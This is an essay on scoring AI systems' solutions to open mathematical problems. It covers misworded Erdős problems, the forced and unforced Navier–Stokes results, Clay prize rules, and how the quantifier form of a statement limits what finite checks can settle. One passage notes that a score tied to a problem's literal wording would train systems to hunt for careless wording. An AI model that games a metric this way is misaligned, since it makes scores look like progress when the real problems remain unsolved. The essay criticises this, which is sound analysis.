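Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that is irreducible, meaning it does not factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients. A number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by the mth power of any prime. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the question gained three conditions after several people had tried to formalize it: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two, and no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides every value of f.

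The condition on k excludes a degenerate case. If k = 3, the question asks for values that no prime divides, and only 1 and −1 qualify. The polynomial can equal either of them only finitely often, so the answer is trivially no. To see why the condition on primes matters, consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial is irreducible and has degree 5, so the question asks for values not divisible by the cube of any prime. But 8 = 2³ divides the product of any five consecutive whole numbers, so it divides every value of f. A system that submitted this polynomial would have refuted the original statement without making progress on the hard cases.

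#### Problem 741: three kinds of density

Problem 741 starts with a set A of whole numbers for which A + A, the set of all sums of two elements of A, has positive density. One part asks whether you can always split A into two sets, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density.

"Density" here means the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to a set, as N grows. If this share approaches a limit, the limit is the natural density. If it keeps fluctuating instead, the highest value it keeps coming close to is the upper density, and the lowest is the lower density. For example, the set of all numbers from 2! to 3!, from 4! to 5!, from 6! to 7! and so on has upper density 1 and lower density 0, so it has no natural density.

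If the problem means upper density, the answer is yes. The proof divides the whole numbers into fast-growing blocks, each ending at an N where A + A contains at least a fixed positive share of the numbers up to N. It assigns the elements of A in successive blocks alternately to A₁ and A₂. If the blocks grow fast enough, the sums from each half make up at least a fixed positive share of the numbers up to the end of each of its own blocks. But that half receives no elements in the next block, so its share falls toward zero. The method fails if "positive density" requires a positive share at every large N. Since Erdős's wording does not determine which density he meant, Adamczewski and Bloom were right not to count the problem as unambiguously settled.

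### The four alternatives for Navier–Stokes

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem is more careful than a remark by Erdős, yet mathematicians still disagree about whether a proof that fits its text solves the problem. The equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and f is an external force such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid is incompressible. The question is whether motion that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the fluid's velocity can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

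*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In the table, u₀ is the initial velocity, and "solution" means a smooth solution that lasts for all time. The initial velocity and the force must also be smooth. In A and C, they must also decay at large distances, and the solution must have bounded energy.

| Alternative | Space | Statement |
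|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | For all u₀, with f = 0, there exists a solution |
| B | Periodic (the fluid repeats like a tiling) | For all periodic u₀, with f = 0, there exists a solution |
| C | Infinite | There exist u₀ and f such that no pair (u, p) is a solution |
| D | Periodic | There exist periodic u₀ and f such that no pair (u, p) is a solution |

C is weaker than the negation of A, which is "there exists u₀ such that, with f = 0, no solution exists". C also lets the solver choose the force, which makes it easier to prove. Anyone who refutes A also proves C, because zero is a smooth force, but a proof of C with a nonzero force does not refute A. Both would be true if solutions could break down only under a nonzero force, but they cannot both be false. Fefferman offered a choice of statements to prove in order to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the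 problem".

The periodic alternatives originally required the velocity, but not the pressure, to repeat from tile to tile. A pressure that does not repeat can push the whole fluid along, and Tao (2011) used this in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* to remove the force from the problem. Taken literally, then, D was the negation of B, and proving it would have required blowup without a force. Tao called this a technical loophole and proposed a fix. An erratum now attached to the official statement requires the pressure to repeat too, which makes D a weaker claim than the negation of B. Tao also remarked that he knew of no other way to derive smoothness with a force from smoothness without one. In infinite space, a proof of A would therefore not have ruled out C by any known argument.

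### OpenAI's proof and the responses to it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group, about 10,000 agents working at once, was one of those looking for blowup. Its main theorem, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is an existence statement: for every viscosity there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded velocity in finite time, while its kinetic energy remains bounded.

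It is easy to find a force that produces a given flow, because f can be whatever is left over when the flow is put into the equation. The hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that becomes narrower and faster. In a ring around its core, the leftover force would become infinite, so the construction adds small oscillating pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part. C requires that no solution exists. One flow that blows up is enough to show this because smooth solutions are unique for as long as they last, so any other solution would have to follow that flow until it blew up.

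The witness for C consists of a fluid at rest and a particular force. Without the force, the fluid stays at rest forever, which is a smooth solution. OpenAI's proof therefore left A and B open.

Lei and Ren (2026) later showed, in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, that the force can be arbitrarily small if the fluid may start in motion. For every ε > 0, there exist an initial velocity and a force smaller than ε that together lead to blowup. This still does not refute A, because the initial velocity depends on ε, and refuting A requires a single initial velocity that leads to blowup with no force.

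Mathematicians welcomed OpenAI's result but differed on what it had settled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics and did not mention the distinction between forced and unforced blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman as saying, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." His view carries some weight because he wrote the official statement and chose to include the forced alternatives. But Scientific American noted that many experts imagine the problem without a force, and that some may regard the proof as a loophole. Since the method depends on the force, it was unclear whether anyone could extend it to the unforced case.

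On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had obtained a singularity without a force, with heavy use of AI. Lei and Ren describe this as an announcement of unforced blowup from smooth initial data. If the initial velocity also dies away at large distances, as Fefferman requires, the result refutes A. Some specialists are either unaware of the result or not convinced by it, since *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), from the same month, still lists the unforced alternatives as open.

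### What the Clay rules provide for

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, responded three days after OpenAI's announcement. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute wrote that the problem "has apparently been settled" and described its own process as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) treats the seven prize problems in two ways. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, a resolution in either direction must meet the same requirements. It must appear in a suitable publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The other five problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, have an extra rule about counterexamples. If a counterexample effectively resolves the problem, its author may receive the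 full prize. If the problem survives once someone reformulates it or removes a special case, the author may receive only a small award from other funds.

The small award was designed for flawed statements. If someone had refuted one of those five problems through an oversight in its wording, the institute could have given them the small award, corrected the text and kept the million dollars for the real problem. But this rule does not cover Navier–Stokes, so the institute cannot use it to treat forced blowup as a special case. The institute does have sole discretion over whether a solution has "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by the Problem's official description". It would be hard to argue that a proof of C fails this test, because the official description asks for a proof of A, B, C or D.

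### Lakatos on changing a definition

Mathematicians have long argued about when a counterexample justifies a new definition. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos examines this question through a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss another of Euler's claims, that every polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

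Another student replies that a hollow cube is not a polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". One can exclude any counterexample this way without learning why the formula failed. He prefers "lemma-incorporation", which starts by finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. The proof in the dialogue removes one face of the polyhedron and stretches the rest out flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, because its inner surface remains closed. The theorem should therefore cover only polyhedra that one can flatten in this way. The new condition also excludes the hollow cube, but it comes from understanding the proof.

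An open conjecture has no proof to go back to, so Lakatos's test has to be adapted. A new condition is easier to defend if it identifies why the counterexample works, or if it was written down before the counterexample was found. The condition on primes in Problem 978 meets the first criterion, because it excludes exactly the polynomials that fail for one simple reason. The harder version of Problem 124 meets the second, because it was in print almost 30 years before Aristotle's proof. Deciding after September 8 that the Navier–Stokes problem had never allowed a force would be monster-barring, because C and D explicitly include one. Mathematicians who care more about the unforced case don't need to redefine the problem, because their question, whether A is true, has always been in the official description.

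### Credit for the text or for the intention

One way to score solutions is to fix the text of each problem in advance and give credit for whatever settles it. Everyone then knows what they have to prove, and nobody can withdraw credit because the answer is disappointing. A program such as the Lean tool Comparator can also apply the rule automatically. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing Lean statement for its Navier–Stokes proof and changed only technical details such as imports and notation, so it could not have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

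However, this rule rewards errors in the problem list. Aletheia would have earned 63 points under it instead of 13, and even more if the list had contained more mistakes. Developers who trained a system to maximize this score would be training it to look for careless wording, which is useful for an editor but is not what people mean by solving open problems.

The alternative is to give credit only for answers to the question as it was evidently meant. This rule would have excluded Aletheia's 50 irrelevant solutions, but experts took a long time to identify them. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which density he had in mind. The rule also lets judges reject any answer they dislike by saying they had meant something harder. As with Epoch AI's notability tiers, even honest judges can bias the score if they review only the problems a system has solved.

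Scoring the Navier–Stokes problem as written gives OpenAI's proof full credit and the unforced result ten weeks later none, because the problem was already settled. This is odd, since unforced blowup is the stronger theorem and would have proved C by itself. Scoring the problem as meant depends on whose intention counts. Fefferman regards the problem as solved in September, while a mathematician who had always imagined it without a force would give most of the credit to the November result. It would have been better to list forced and unforced blowup as separate problems from the start, with a higher value for the unforced one.

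For most lists, the best rule is to score answers against the fixed text unless evidence older than the answer shows that the text is wrong. Such evidence could be an earlier paper, the definitions on a website or a published erratum. Solutions to a flawed text would go in a separate column, much as the Clay Mathematics Institute would pay for them from a separate fund. Under this rule, Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 would go in the separate column, and OpenAI's proof of C would keep full credit. Problem 75 is harder because the website had copied Erdős's paper correctly, and it took outside experts to recognize that he had meant something else. Unless those experts could point to an earlier source, Aletheia would keep the credit, even though Erdős never intended to pose the problem it solved.

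## What a finite check can settle

Even when everyone agrees on what a problem means, its logical form limits what a program can confirm. One line of arithmetic with five numbers was enough to refute Euler's conjecture, but checking a finite list of numbers could not have proved it.

Logicians sort statements about whole numbers by their leading quantifiers in the arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski invented independently in the 1940s. The hierarchy starts from properties that a computer can check for any given number in finitely many steps, such as being prime. Only quantifiers with an infinite range count. "For all numbers below 1,000" covers a finite list, so it is part of the checkable property. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one.

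| Leading quantifiers | Example | What one finite check can do |
|---|---|---|
| There exists | Some covering system has only odd moduli | Prove the statement, by confirming a witness |
| For all | Goldbach's conjecture | Disprove the statement, by confirming a counterexample |
| For all, there exists | The twin prime conjecture | Neither |
| There exists, for all | Only finitely many powers of 2 have no digit 2 in base 3 | Neither |

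The hierarchy continues with longer alternations, but these four forms cover most of the whole-number problems discussed here. A statement's place in the hierarchy doesn't measure its difficulty. "There are infinitely many primes" has the form "for all, there exists", and Euclid's proof takes a paragraph, while Fermat's Last Theorem has only a single "for all" but took more than 350 years to prove.

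### Goldbach's conjecture, odd coverings and twin primes

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. It counts as a plain "for all" statement, even though it also contains "there exist p and q", because p and q must be smaller than n and a computer can try every pair. For 28, it finds 5 + 23. If no pair worked for some n, the conjecture would be false, and anyone could repeat the check. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, but infinitely many remain unchecked.

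If someone showed that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would have to be true, because if it were false, a routine calculation with a counterexample would disprove it.

A covering system is a finite list of arithmetic progressions, each with a different step size, or modulus, that together contain every whole number. In an example Erdős gave, the progressions are the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, 0 by 3, 1 by 4, 3 by 8, 7 by 12 and 23 by 24. The pattern repeats every 24 numbers, so checking 24 consecutive numbers confirms that the system covers every whole number.

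The odd covering problem asks whether a covering system can have only odd moduli greater than 1. It was still open in August 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom included it among their 68 conjectures. A program could check such a system in the same way as Erdős's example, but no number of failed searches would show that none exists. The seminar notes *The Odd Covering Problem and Its Relatives, Part I* list a prize for each answer: $2,000 from the mathematician John Selfridge for constructing such a system, and $25 from Erdős for a proof that none exists.

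Adamczewski and Bloom list the claim that an odd covering system exists. On the website Open Problem Garden, Samal (2007) states the conjecture as the claim that none does. An example of an odd covering system would prove the first version and disprove the second. With either version, a finite check can settle the question only if one exists.

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Equivalently, for every n there is a prime p > n such that p + 2 is also prime. Unlike in Goldbach's conjecture, nothing limits how far past n one might have to look. Finding another pair does not prove the conjecture, because the pairs could run out later, and a long stretch without pairs does not disprove it, because they could start again.

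The Collatz conjecture, like Goldbach's, makes a claim about individual numbers, but nobody knows a limit on how many steps a number might need to reach 1. If some number's sequence returned to its starting point without reaching 1, a computer could confirm the counterexample. A number whose sequence grew forever would also be a counterexample, but no finite run could distinguish it from one that takes a very long time to reach 1.

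### The Riemann hypothesis as a statement about whole numbers

The wording of a statement can hide its form completely. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and it does not look like something one could test on one whole number at a time. But in 1984 Guy Robin proved that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers, and Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, simplified the inequality. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

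σ(n) ≤ H_n + e^(H_n) · log(H_n),

where log is the natural logarithm and the two sides are equal only for n = 1.

The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so σ(6) = 12. On the right, H_6 = 2.45, e^2.45 ≈ 11.59 and log(2.45) ≈ 0.896, which gives about 12.83. The inequality holds by a small margin, and the margin is even smaller for n = 12, with 28 on the left and about 28.32 on the right.

Robin's version is σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n ≥ 5,041, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The range starts there because the inequality fails at 5,040, where the left side is 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. Lagarias's right side is slightly larger than Robin's, so his inequality holds wherever Robin's does, and a computer check confirmed it for the numbers up to 5,040. For the converse, Lagarias used another of Robin's results. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, σ(n) would exceed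 Robin's bound for infinitely many n, and when those n are large enough, the excess would be greater than the amount Lagarias had added.

Testing whole numbers one at a time could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis by finding a counterexample, but it could never have proved it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof that rules out every counterexample at once.

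### Falsifiable, verifiable and decidable problems

Thomas Bloom's website, Erdős Problems, uses a version of this classification for open problems. It marks a problem as falsifiable if a finite counterexample could disprove it, verifiable if a finite example could prove it, and decidable if only a finite computation remains. Other open problems on the site carry the note that they "cannot be resolved with a finite computation". The note refers to checking cases or examples. A written proof is also finite, and it could settle a problem of any form.

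Telling which label fits can take some work, as three of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures show:

- **Problem 242** is the conjecture that for every n > 2 there are whole numbers x < y < z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. For n = 5, one solution is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Nothing in the wording limits x, y and z, but 1/x is the largest of the three fractions, so x must lie between n/4 and 3n/4. Each x leaves finitely many choices for y, and y determines z. A computer can therefore try every possibility for a given n, which makes the conjecture falsifiable.
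- **Problem 647** is the conjecture that some n > 24 satisfies m + τ(m) ≤ n + 2 for all m < n, where τ(m) is the number of divisors of m. The number 24 itself satisfies this. Here "for all" covers only the numbers below n, so a single n could prove the conjecture, which makes it verifiable.
- **Problem 376** is the conjecture that infinitely many n have a certain divisibility property. As with twin primes, no single n could prove or disprove it.

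Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts the public database behind the site. On October 17, 2026, the database contained 1,221 problems, 645 of them unresolved.

| Label | Problems | Share of unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable | 25 | 3.9% |
| Verifiable | 7 | 1.1% |
| Decidable | 8 | 1.2% |
| Open, with none of these labels | 593 | 91.9% |
| Not provable, not disprovable, or neither, from the standard axioms of set theory | 12 | 1.9% |

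These counts are approximate. In a Lean community discussion in February 2026, Bloom described the labels as summaries that are "sometimes somewhat arbitrary". The discussion began because contributors to *Formal Conjectures* wanted to track how many open Erdős problems had a Lean statement, so they had to decide which problems were open. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, suggested counting the falsifiable and verifiable problems along with those marked open, a total of 685 at the time. Huschenbeth then noticed that the site showed Problem 580 as open even though it was decidable, perhaps because the remaining computation was "galactic". The contributors agreed to add the eight decidable problems.

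Bloom said he decides by hand whether the site shows a problem as solved. When someone has proved a statement for all large numbers and only a finite computation remains, he considers whether the problem is solved partly a matter of taste. That may be reasonable for a website, since mathematicians often lose interest once only small cases are left. Scoring requires a stricter rule, and the contributors' choice is better because nobody knows the answer until someone completes the computation.

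### Checkable in principle and small enough to check

A finite computation can be far too long for any computer. The weak Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers, but his proof gave no explicit bound. A student of his later showed that 3^(3^15) was large enough. Only finitely many cases then remained, so a finite computation could in principle settle the conjecture, but that bound has more than 6.8 million digits and nobody could have checked all the cases below it.

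Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof lowered the threshold to 10^27, which still left too many numbers to check one by one. Helfgott and David Platt therefore built a ladder of primes extending past the threshold, with gaps small enough that every odd number in the range is the sum of a prime on the ladder and an even number no greater than 4 × 10^18. Computers had already confirmed that every such even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so each odd number is the sum of three. A finite check of Goldbach's conjecture, which could never prove the conjecture itself, thus helped complete the proof of a weaker one.

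Counterexamples can also be too large to check directly. For every x that anyone has tested, the number of primes up to x is smaller than a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral. The claim that the estimate is always too high is falsifiable, but refuting it took a theoretical argument. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the number of primes eventually overtakes the estimate, without identifying an x where it does. Later work located a crossing near 1.4 × 10^316, far beyond any direct count of primes.

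A check can still be feasible when the numbers involved are very large. Lagarias notes that any counterexample to his inequality would have to be very large, but *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) gives a formula that makes σ(n) easy to calculate from the prime factors of n, even if n is enormous. A search also would not have had to try every number. If any counterexample existed, at least one would belong to a sparse family that Lagarias calls colossally abundant numbers. Their prime factorizations follow a regular pattern, and only 22 of them are below 10^18.

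### One-sided checks as a measure of ability

Adamczewski and Bloom call computational checking "one-sided". A counterexample could disprove any of the 25 falsifiable problems if it is false, and a witness could prove any of the 7 verifiable ones if it is true. No single object could settle any of the 593 problems that are not labelled falsifiable, verifiable or decidable. A system that could find every witness and counterexample that exists would therefore settle at most 32 of the 645 unresolved problems by submitting one, plus perhaps some of the decidable ones.

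One-sided checks also make failures hard to interpret. If an AI finds no odd covering system, it may have searched badly, or there may be none to find. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its benchmark of checkable objects have no solution, and adds that some objects may exist but be too large to verify. A perfect system might therefore solve only 60% to 90% of the problems, or somewhat fewer if some objects are too large to verify.

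Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It kept problems with little consensus, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a question about four-dimensional spheres. This is sensible because we would learn very little from a task that almost everyone believes is impossible. But as a result, an AI system can't get credit on the benchmark for proving a universal statement that mathematicians are confident is true.

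The form of the check can create an apparent pattern in what AI systems are good at. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 falsifiable conjectures, 80 of them true, and accepts only counterexamples. The highest possible score is 20, and every success is a disproof. A system that could prove all 80 true conjectures but refute none of the others would score zero.

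## How a universal statement can be rewritten as an existence statement

To compare AI systems on theorems and counterexamples, we have to sort their results into those two groups. The obvious rule is to count whatever refutes a universal statement as a counterexample, but Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that this gives the wrong answer for a famous theorem. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* uses a version of the rule, in which a counterexample is one object for which a general claim fails. The rule is attractive because it seems to require only a look at the quantifiers and no mathematical judgment.

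### Vinogradov's theorem as a "counterexample"

Vinogradov's theorem of 1937 is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. In full:

there exists N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there exist primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.

The negation of Vinogradov's three-primes theorem is that, for every N, some odd n ≥ N is not a sum of three primes. This is a universal statement about N, and Vinogradov proved that it fails for some N. Under the naive rule, he therefore found a counterexample. Gowers answers that the result is obviously a theorem. The whole difficulty lies in showing that an arbitrary large odd n is a sum of three primes, and the choice of N is secondary.

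Requiring the solver to name the object would not save the rule. Vinogradov didn't name one. According to *The ternary Goldbach problem* (Helfgott, 2014), his student Borozdkin obtained the first explicit value, e^(e^(e^41.96)), in 1939, and Helfgott's 2013 proof shows that N = 7 works. Under the amended rule, Vinogradov's result would have counted as a theorem for two years and then as a counterexample. The number is also useless on its own, because every number above 7 is a witness as well and a program that received "7" would still have infinitely many odd numbers to check.

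The amended rule would also exclude results that refuted a claim people had reason to believe. For example, Littlewood proved that the logarithmic integral sometimes underestimates the number of primes, but he gave no number where this happens. He proved it separately for the case where the Riemann hypothesis is true and the case where it is false. Powell (2024), in *Quantitative results for stochastic processes*, calls the proof "utterly nonconstructive".

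### Moving a quantifier to the front

Some rewritings are harmless because the two versions are equivalent and a routine step turns a proof of one into a proof of the other. Even these rewritings can change the leading quantifier.

Consider the theorem that Goldbach's conjecture implies the weak Goldbach conjecture. To prove it, subtract 3 from an odd number greater than 5 and write the remaining even number as a sum of two primes. The theorem connects two universal statements, and logic allows either of them to supply the leading quantifier:

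- For every odd n > 5 there exists an even m > 2 such that, if m is a sum of two primes, then n is a sum of three.
- There exists an even m > 2 such that, for every odd n > 5, if m is a sum of two primes, then n is a sum of three.

When n comes first, m = n − 3 works. The version with m first follows from the same theorem, although it looks stronger because a single m has to work for every n. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, m can be an even number that is not a sum of two primes, which makes the "if" part false. If the conjecture is true, every odd n > 5 is a sum of three primes, so any m works. Kohlenbach's *On the No-Counterexample Interpretation* (1997) lists four such arrangements of one formula, two beginning with "there exists" and two with "for all".

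Another rewriting, Skolemization, has its name from the logician Thoralf Skolem. It replaces

for every x there exists y such that P(x, y)

with

there exists a function f such that, for every x, P(x, f(x)).

Euclid's theorem, that for every n there is a prime greater than n, can be rewritten as an existence statement: there is a function f such that, for every n, f(n) is a prime greater than n. A witness is the function f where f(n) is the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, and n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For example, 4! + 1 = 25, so f(4) = 5. The prime f(n) is always greater than n because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1.

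Gowers regards this as more than a logical trick, since mathematicians often think of such a problem as a search for a recipe. But the work is the same, because showing that f always gives a larger prime means proving the original theorem. With whole numbers, once someone has proved that a suitable y always exists, f(x) can be the smallest one, so the solver doesn't need a clever recipe.

### Conjectures as polynomial equations

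A more drastic rewriting changes what the statement appears to be about. A set of whole numbers is listable if a program can print its members one by one, without missing any. The composite numbers, for example, are listable. An equation can also describe them, since t is composite exactly when

(x + 2)(y + 2) − t = 0

has a solution in whole numbers x and y, with 0 allowed. For t = 15, one solution is x = 1 and y = 3. For t = 7 there is none, so "7 is prime" and "(x + 2)(y + 2) − 7 = 0 has no solution" are the same claim.

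The logician Martin Davis conjectured that every listable set has a description of this kind, with a polynomial in place of (x + 2)(y + 2) − t. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, recounts that Davis and Hilary Putnam "almost proved" it. They had to allow variables in exponents and assumed that there are arithmetic progressions of primes of every length, which nobody had proved at the time. Julia Robinson removed the assumption, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich removed the need for variables in exponents.

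Their theorem applies to every falsifiable conjecture about whole numbers. A program can test one number after another and print the failures, so the counterexamples form a listable set. *Undecidability in number theory* (2013) uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example. There is a polynomial g such that g(t, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution exactly when t is a counterexample, so Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to the statement that

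g(t, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no whole-number solution.

*On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (2023) describes two ways to do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. The four color theorem also has an equation, although it concerns the coloring of maps.

The rewritten conjecture is still a universal statement, since it covers all values of the variables. Its negation is that some list of numbers solves an equation, which has the same form as the problem Lander and Parkin solved for fifth powers. Someone could therefore present the Riemann hypothesis as the problem of finding whole numbers that make this polynomial zero, or proving that there are none.

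Nobody would want to attack it in that form. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) notes that the equations are even more complicated than the problems they encode. It quotes Matiyasevich's suggestion to "reverse the order of things" and treat the proofs of famous theorems as tools for handling equations. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also proves that one enormous polynomial equation has no solution. A list with separate entries for the hypothesis and the equation would have recorded two solved problems, and whoever compiled it could easily have added a third by choosing another polynomial.

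### Separating lines and invariants

Some universal statements also have witnesses. For example, the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) consists of the weighted averages a·(0,0) + b·(1,0) + c·(0,1), where the weights a, b and c are nonnegative and add up to 1. The claim that (2,2) lies outside the triangle is universal because it means that, for all such weights, the average is not (2,2).

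To prove it, add the coordinates of each point. The function x + y is at most 1 at all three corners, so it is at most 1 at every average of them, but at (2,2) it is 4. The line x + y = 1 therefore separates the point from the triangle. In general, if A is a closed and bounded set and v is a point, these two statements are equivalent:

- For every weighted average w of points of A, w ≠ v.
- There exist a linear function φ and a number λ such that φ(v) > λ and, for every a in A, φ(a) ≤ λ.

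The equivalence is an example of duality, and it changes what a program can check. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but for the triangle it is enough to evaluate x + y at the three corners and one further point. If a point lies inside the triangle, its weights are the witness. For example, (1/4, 1/4) has weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A short calculation can therefore confirm whichever answer is right. In the odd covering problem, only one of the two answers could have a finite example to check.

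Invariants play a similar role in topology, which treats two surfaces as the same if some map between them matches their points one to one and is continuous in both directions. The statement that a torus (the surface of a ring) differs from a sphere is universal, because every map from one to the other must fail. The usual proof relies on an existence statement:

there exists an invariant I such that I(torus) ≠ I(sphere).

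An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for any two topologically equivalent surfaces. Euler's V − E + F is an example. It equals 2 for a cube, which is topologically a sphere. For a square picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners, which is topologically a torus, it equals 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

In addition to these two values, a complete proof must show that V − E + F is an invariant, which is a universal statement about surfaces. The rewriting is also useful only if the invariant is required to be easy to calculate. For example, labeling a surface 1 if it is the same as a sphere and 0 otherwise gives an invariant, but finding its value for the torus requires answering the original question. An invariant can also have the same value for different surfaces. V − E + F is 0 for both the torus and the Klein bottle, a one-sided closed surface.

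Gowers gives separating functions and invariants as examples, and finds it natural to call the results theorems proved through an existence statement. He suggests that this may be because the theorem is what interests us in the end, but he considers "what interests us" too vague to define a counterexample.

### Rewritings that change the task

Replacing "every odd n > 5" with "every odd n from some N onward" turns the weak Goldbach conjecture into a statement that begins with "there exists", but the new statement is Vinogradov's theorem, which is weaker. Mathematicians needed another 76 years to prove the full conjecture. Anyone credited with the conjecture for proving the reworded version would have solved an easier problem.

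#### Functions that nobody can specify

Skolemization, the step from "for every x there exists y" to "there exists f", can make a statement stronger. For example, every set in a collection of nonempty sets trivially has a member, but the rewritten version is that a single function picks a member from every set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives this step as the standard logical form of the axiom of choice.

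For pairs of real numbers, a choice function can pick the smaller number, so no special axiom is needed. For pairs of sets of real numbers, there is no obvious rule. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the other standard axioms cannot prove that a choice function always exists, even when the pairs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, and Lean's three standard axioms include a form of it, so the stronger version rarely causes problems in practice. But the equivalence still depends on an assumption that the original statement did not need.

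The task changes far more if the solver has to supply the function as a program. For example, every computer program either stops or runs forever, so it is trivial to show that there is a function that gives the correct answer, for every program, to whether it stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute that function, so the solver cannot supply it as a program.

#### Kreisel's no-counterexample interpretation

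The logician Georg Kreisel introduced a rewriting that goes in the opposite direction, from "there exists" to "for all". It replaces

there exists x such that, for every y, A(x, y)

with

for every function h there exists x such that A(x, h(x)).

Here h is a proposed counterexample, a function that assigns to each x a y meant to make A(x, y) false. The original statement is true exactly when no h makes A(x, h(x)) false for every x, which is why this is called the no-counterexample interpretation.

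Suppose the function g maps whole numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) to whole numbers. Then g has a smallest value, so there is an x such that g(x) ≤ g(y) for every y. No general procedure can find this x by looking up values of g, because a smaller value might come later. Kreisel's version requires only that, for each function h from whole numbers to whole numbers, there is an x with g(x) ≤ g(h(x)). We can find such an x by starting at x = 0 and replacing x with h(x) as long as g(h(x)) < g(x). Each replacement lowers g(x) by at least 1, so if g(0) = 5, the search ends after at most five replacements.

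The two statements are equivalent, but no general procedure can find the object that one requires, while a short program can always find what the other requires. Kohlenbach explains that Kreisel proved more generally that for any theorem that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, there is a computable way to answer every h. The approach also has practical uses. According to Powell, Kreisel extracted computable bounds from Littlewood's proof in 1952.

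#### Having a proof

One rewriting works for every statement S, whatever its quantifiers:

there exists a finite text that is a proof of S.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a universal statement, but "Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof" is an existence statement, and Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean are a witness that the kernel can check. They also refute the universal statement that no text proves Fermat's Last Theorem, and since the same is true of any theorem and its proof, the naive rule counts every proof ever found as a counterexample.

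If the axioms are sound, the existence statement "S has a proof" is stronger than S itself. Whatever has a proof is then true, but Gödel showed that any consistent and reasonable list of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true universal statements without a proof. The existence statement also better describes what a solver has to deliver, because solvers earn credit on a benchmark for proving S, not for S being true.

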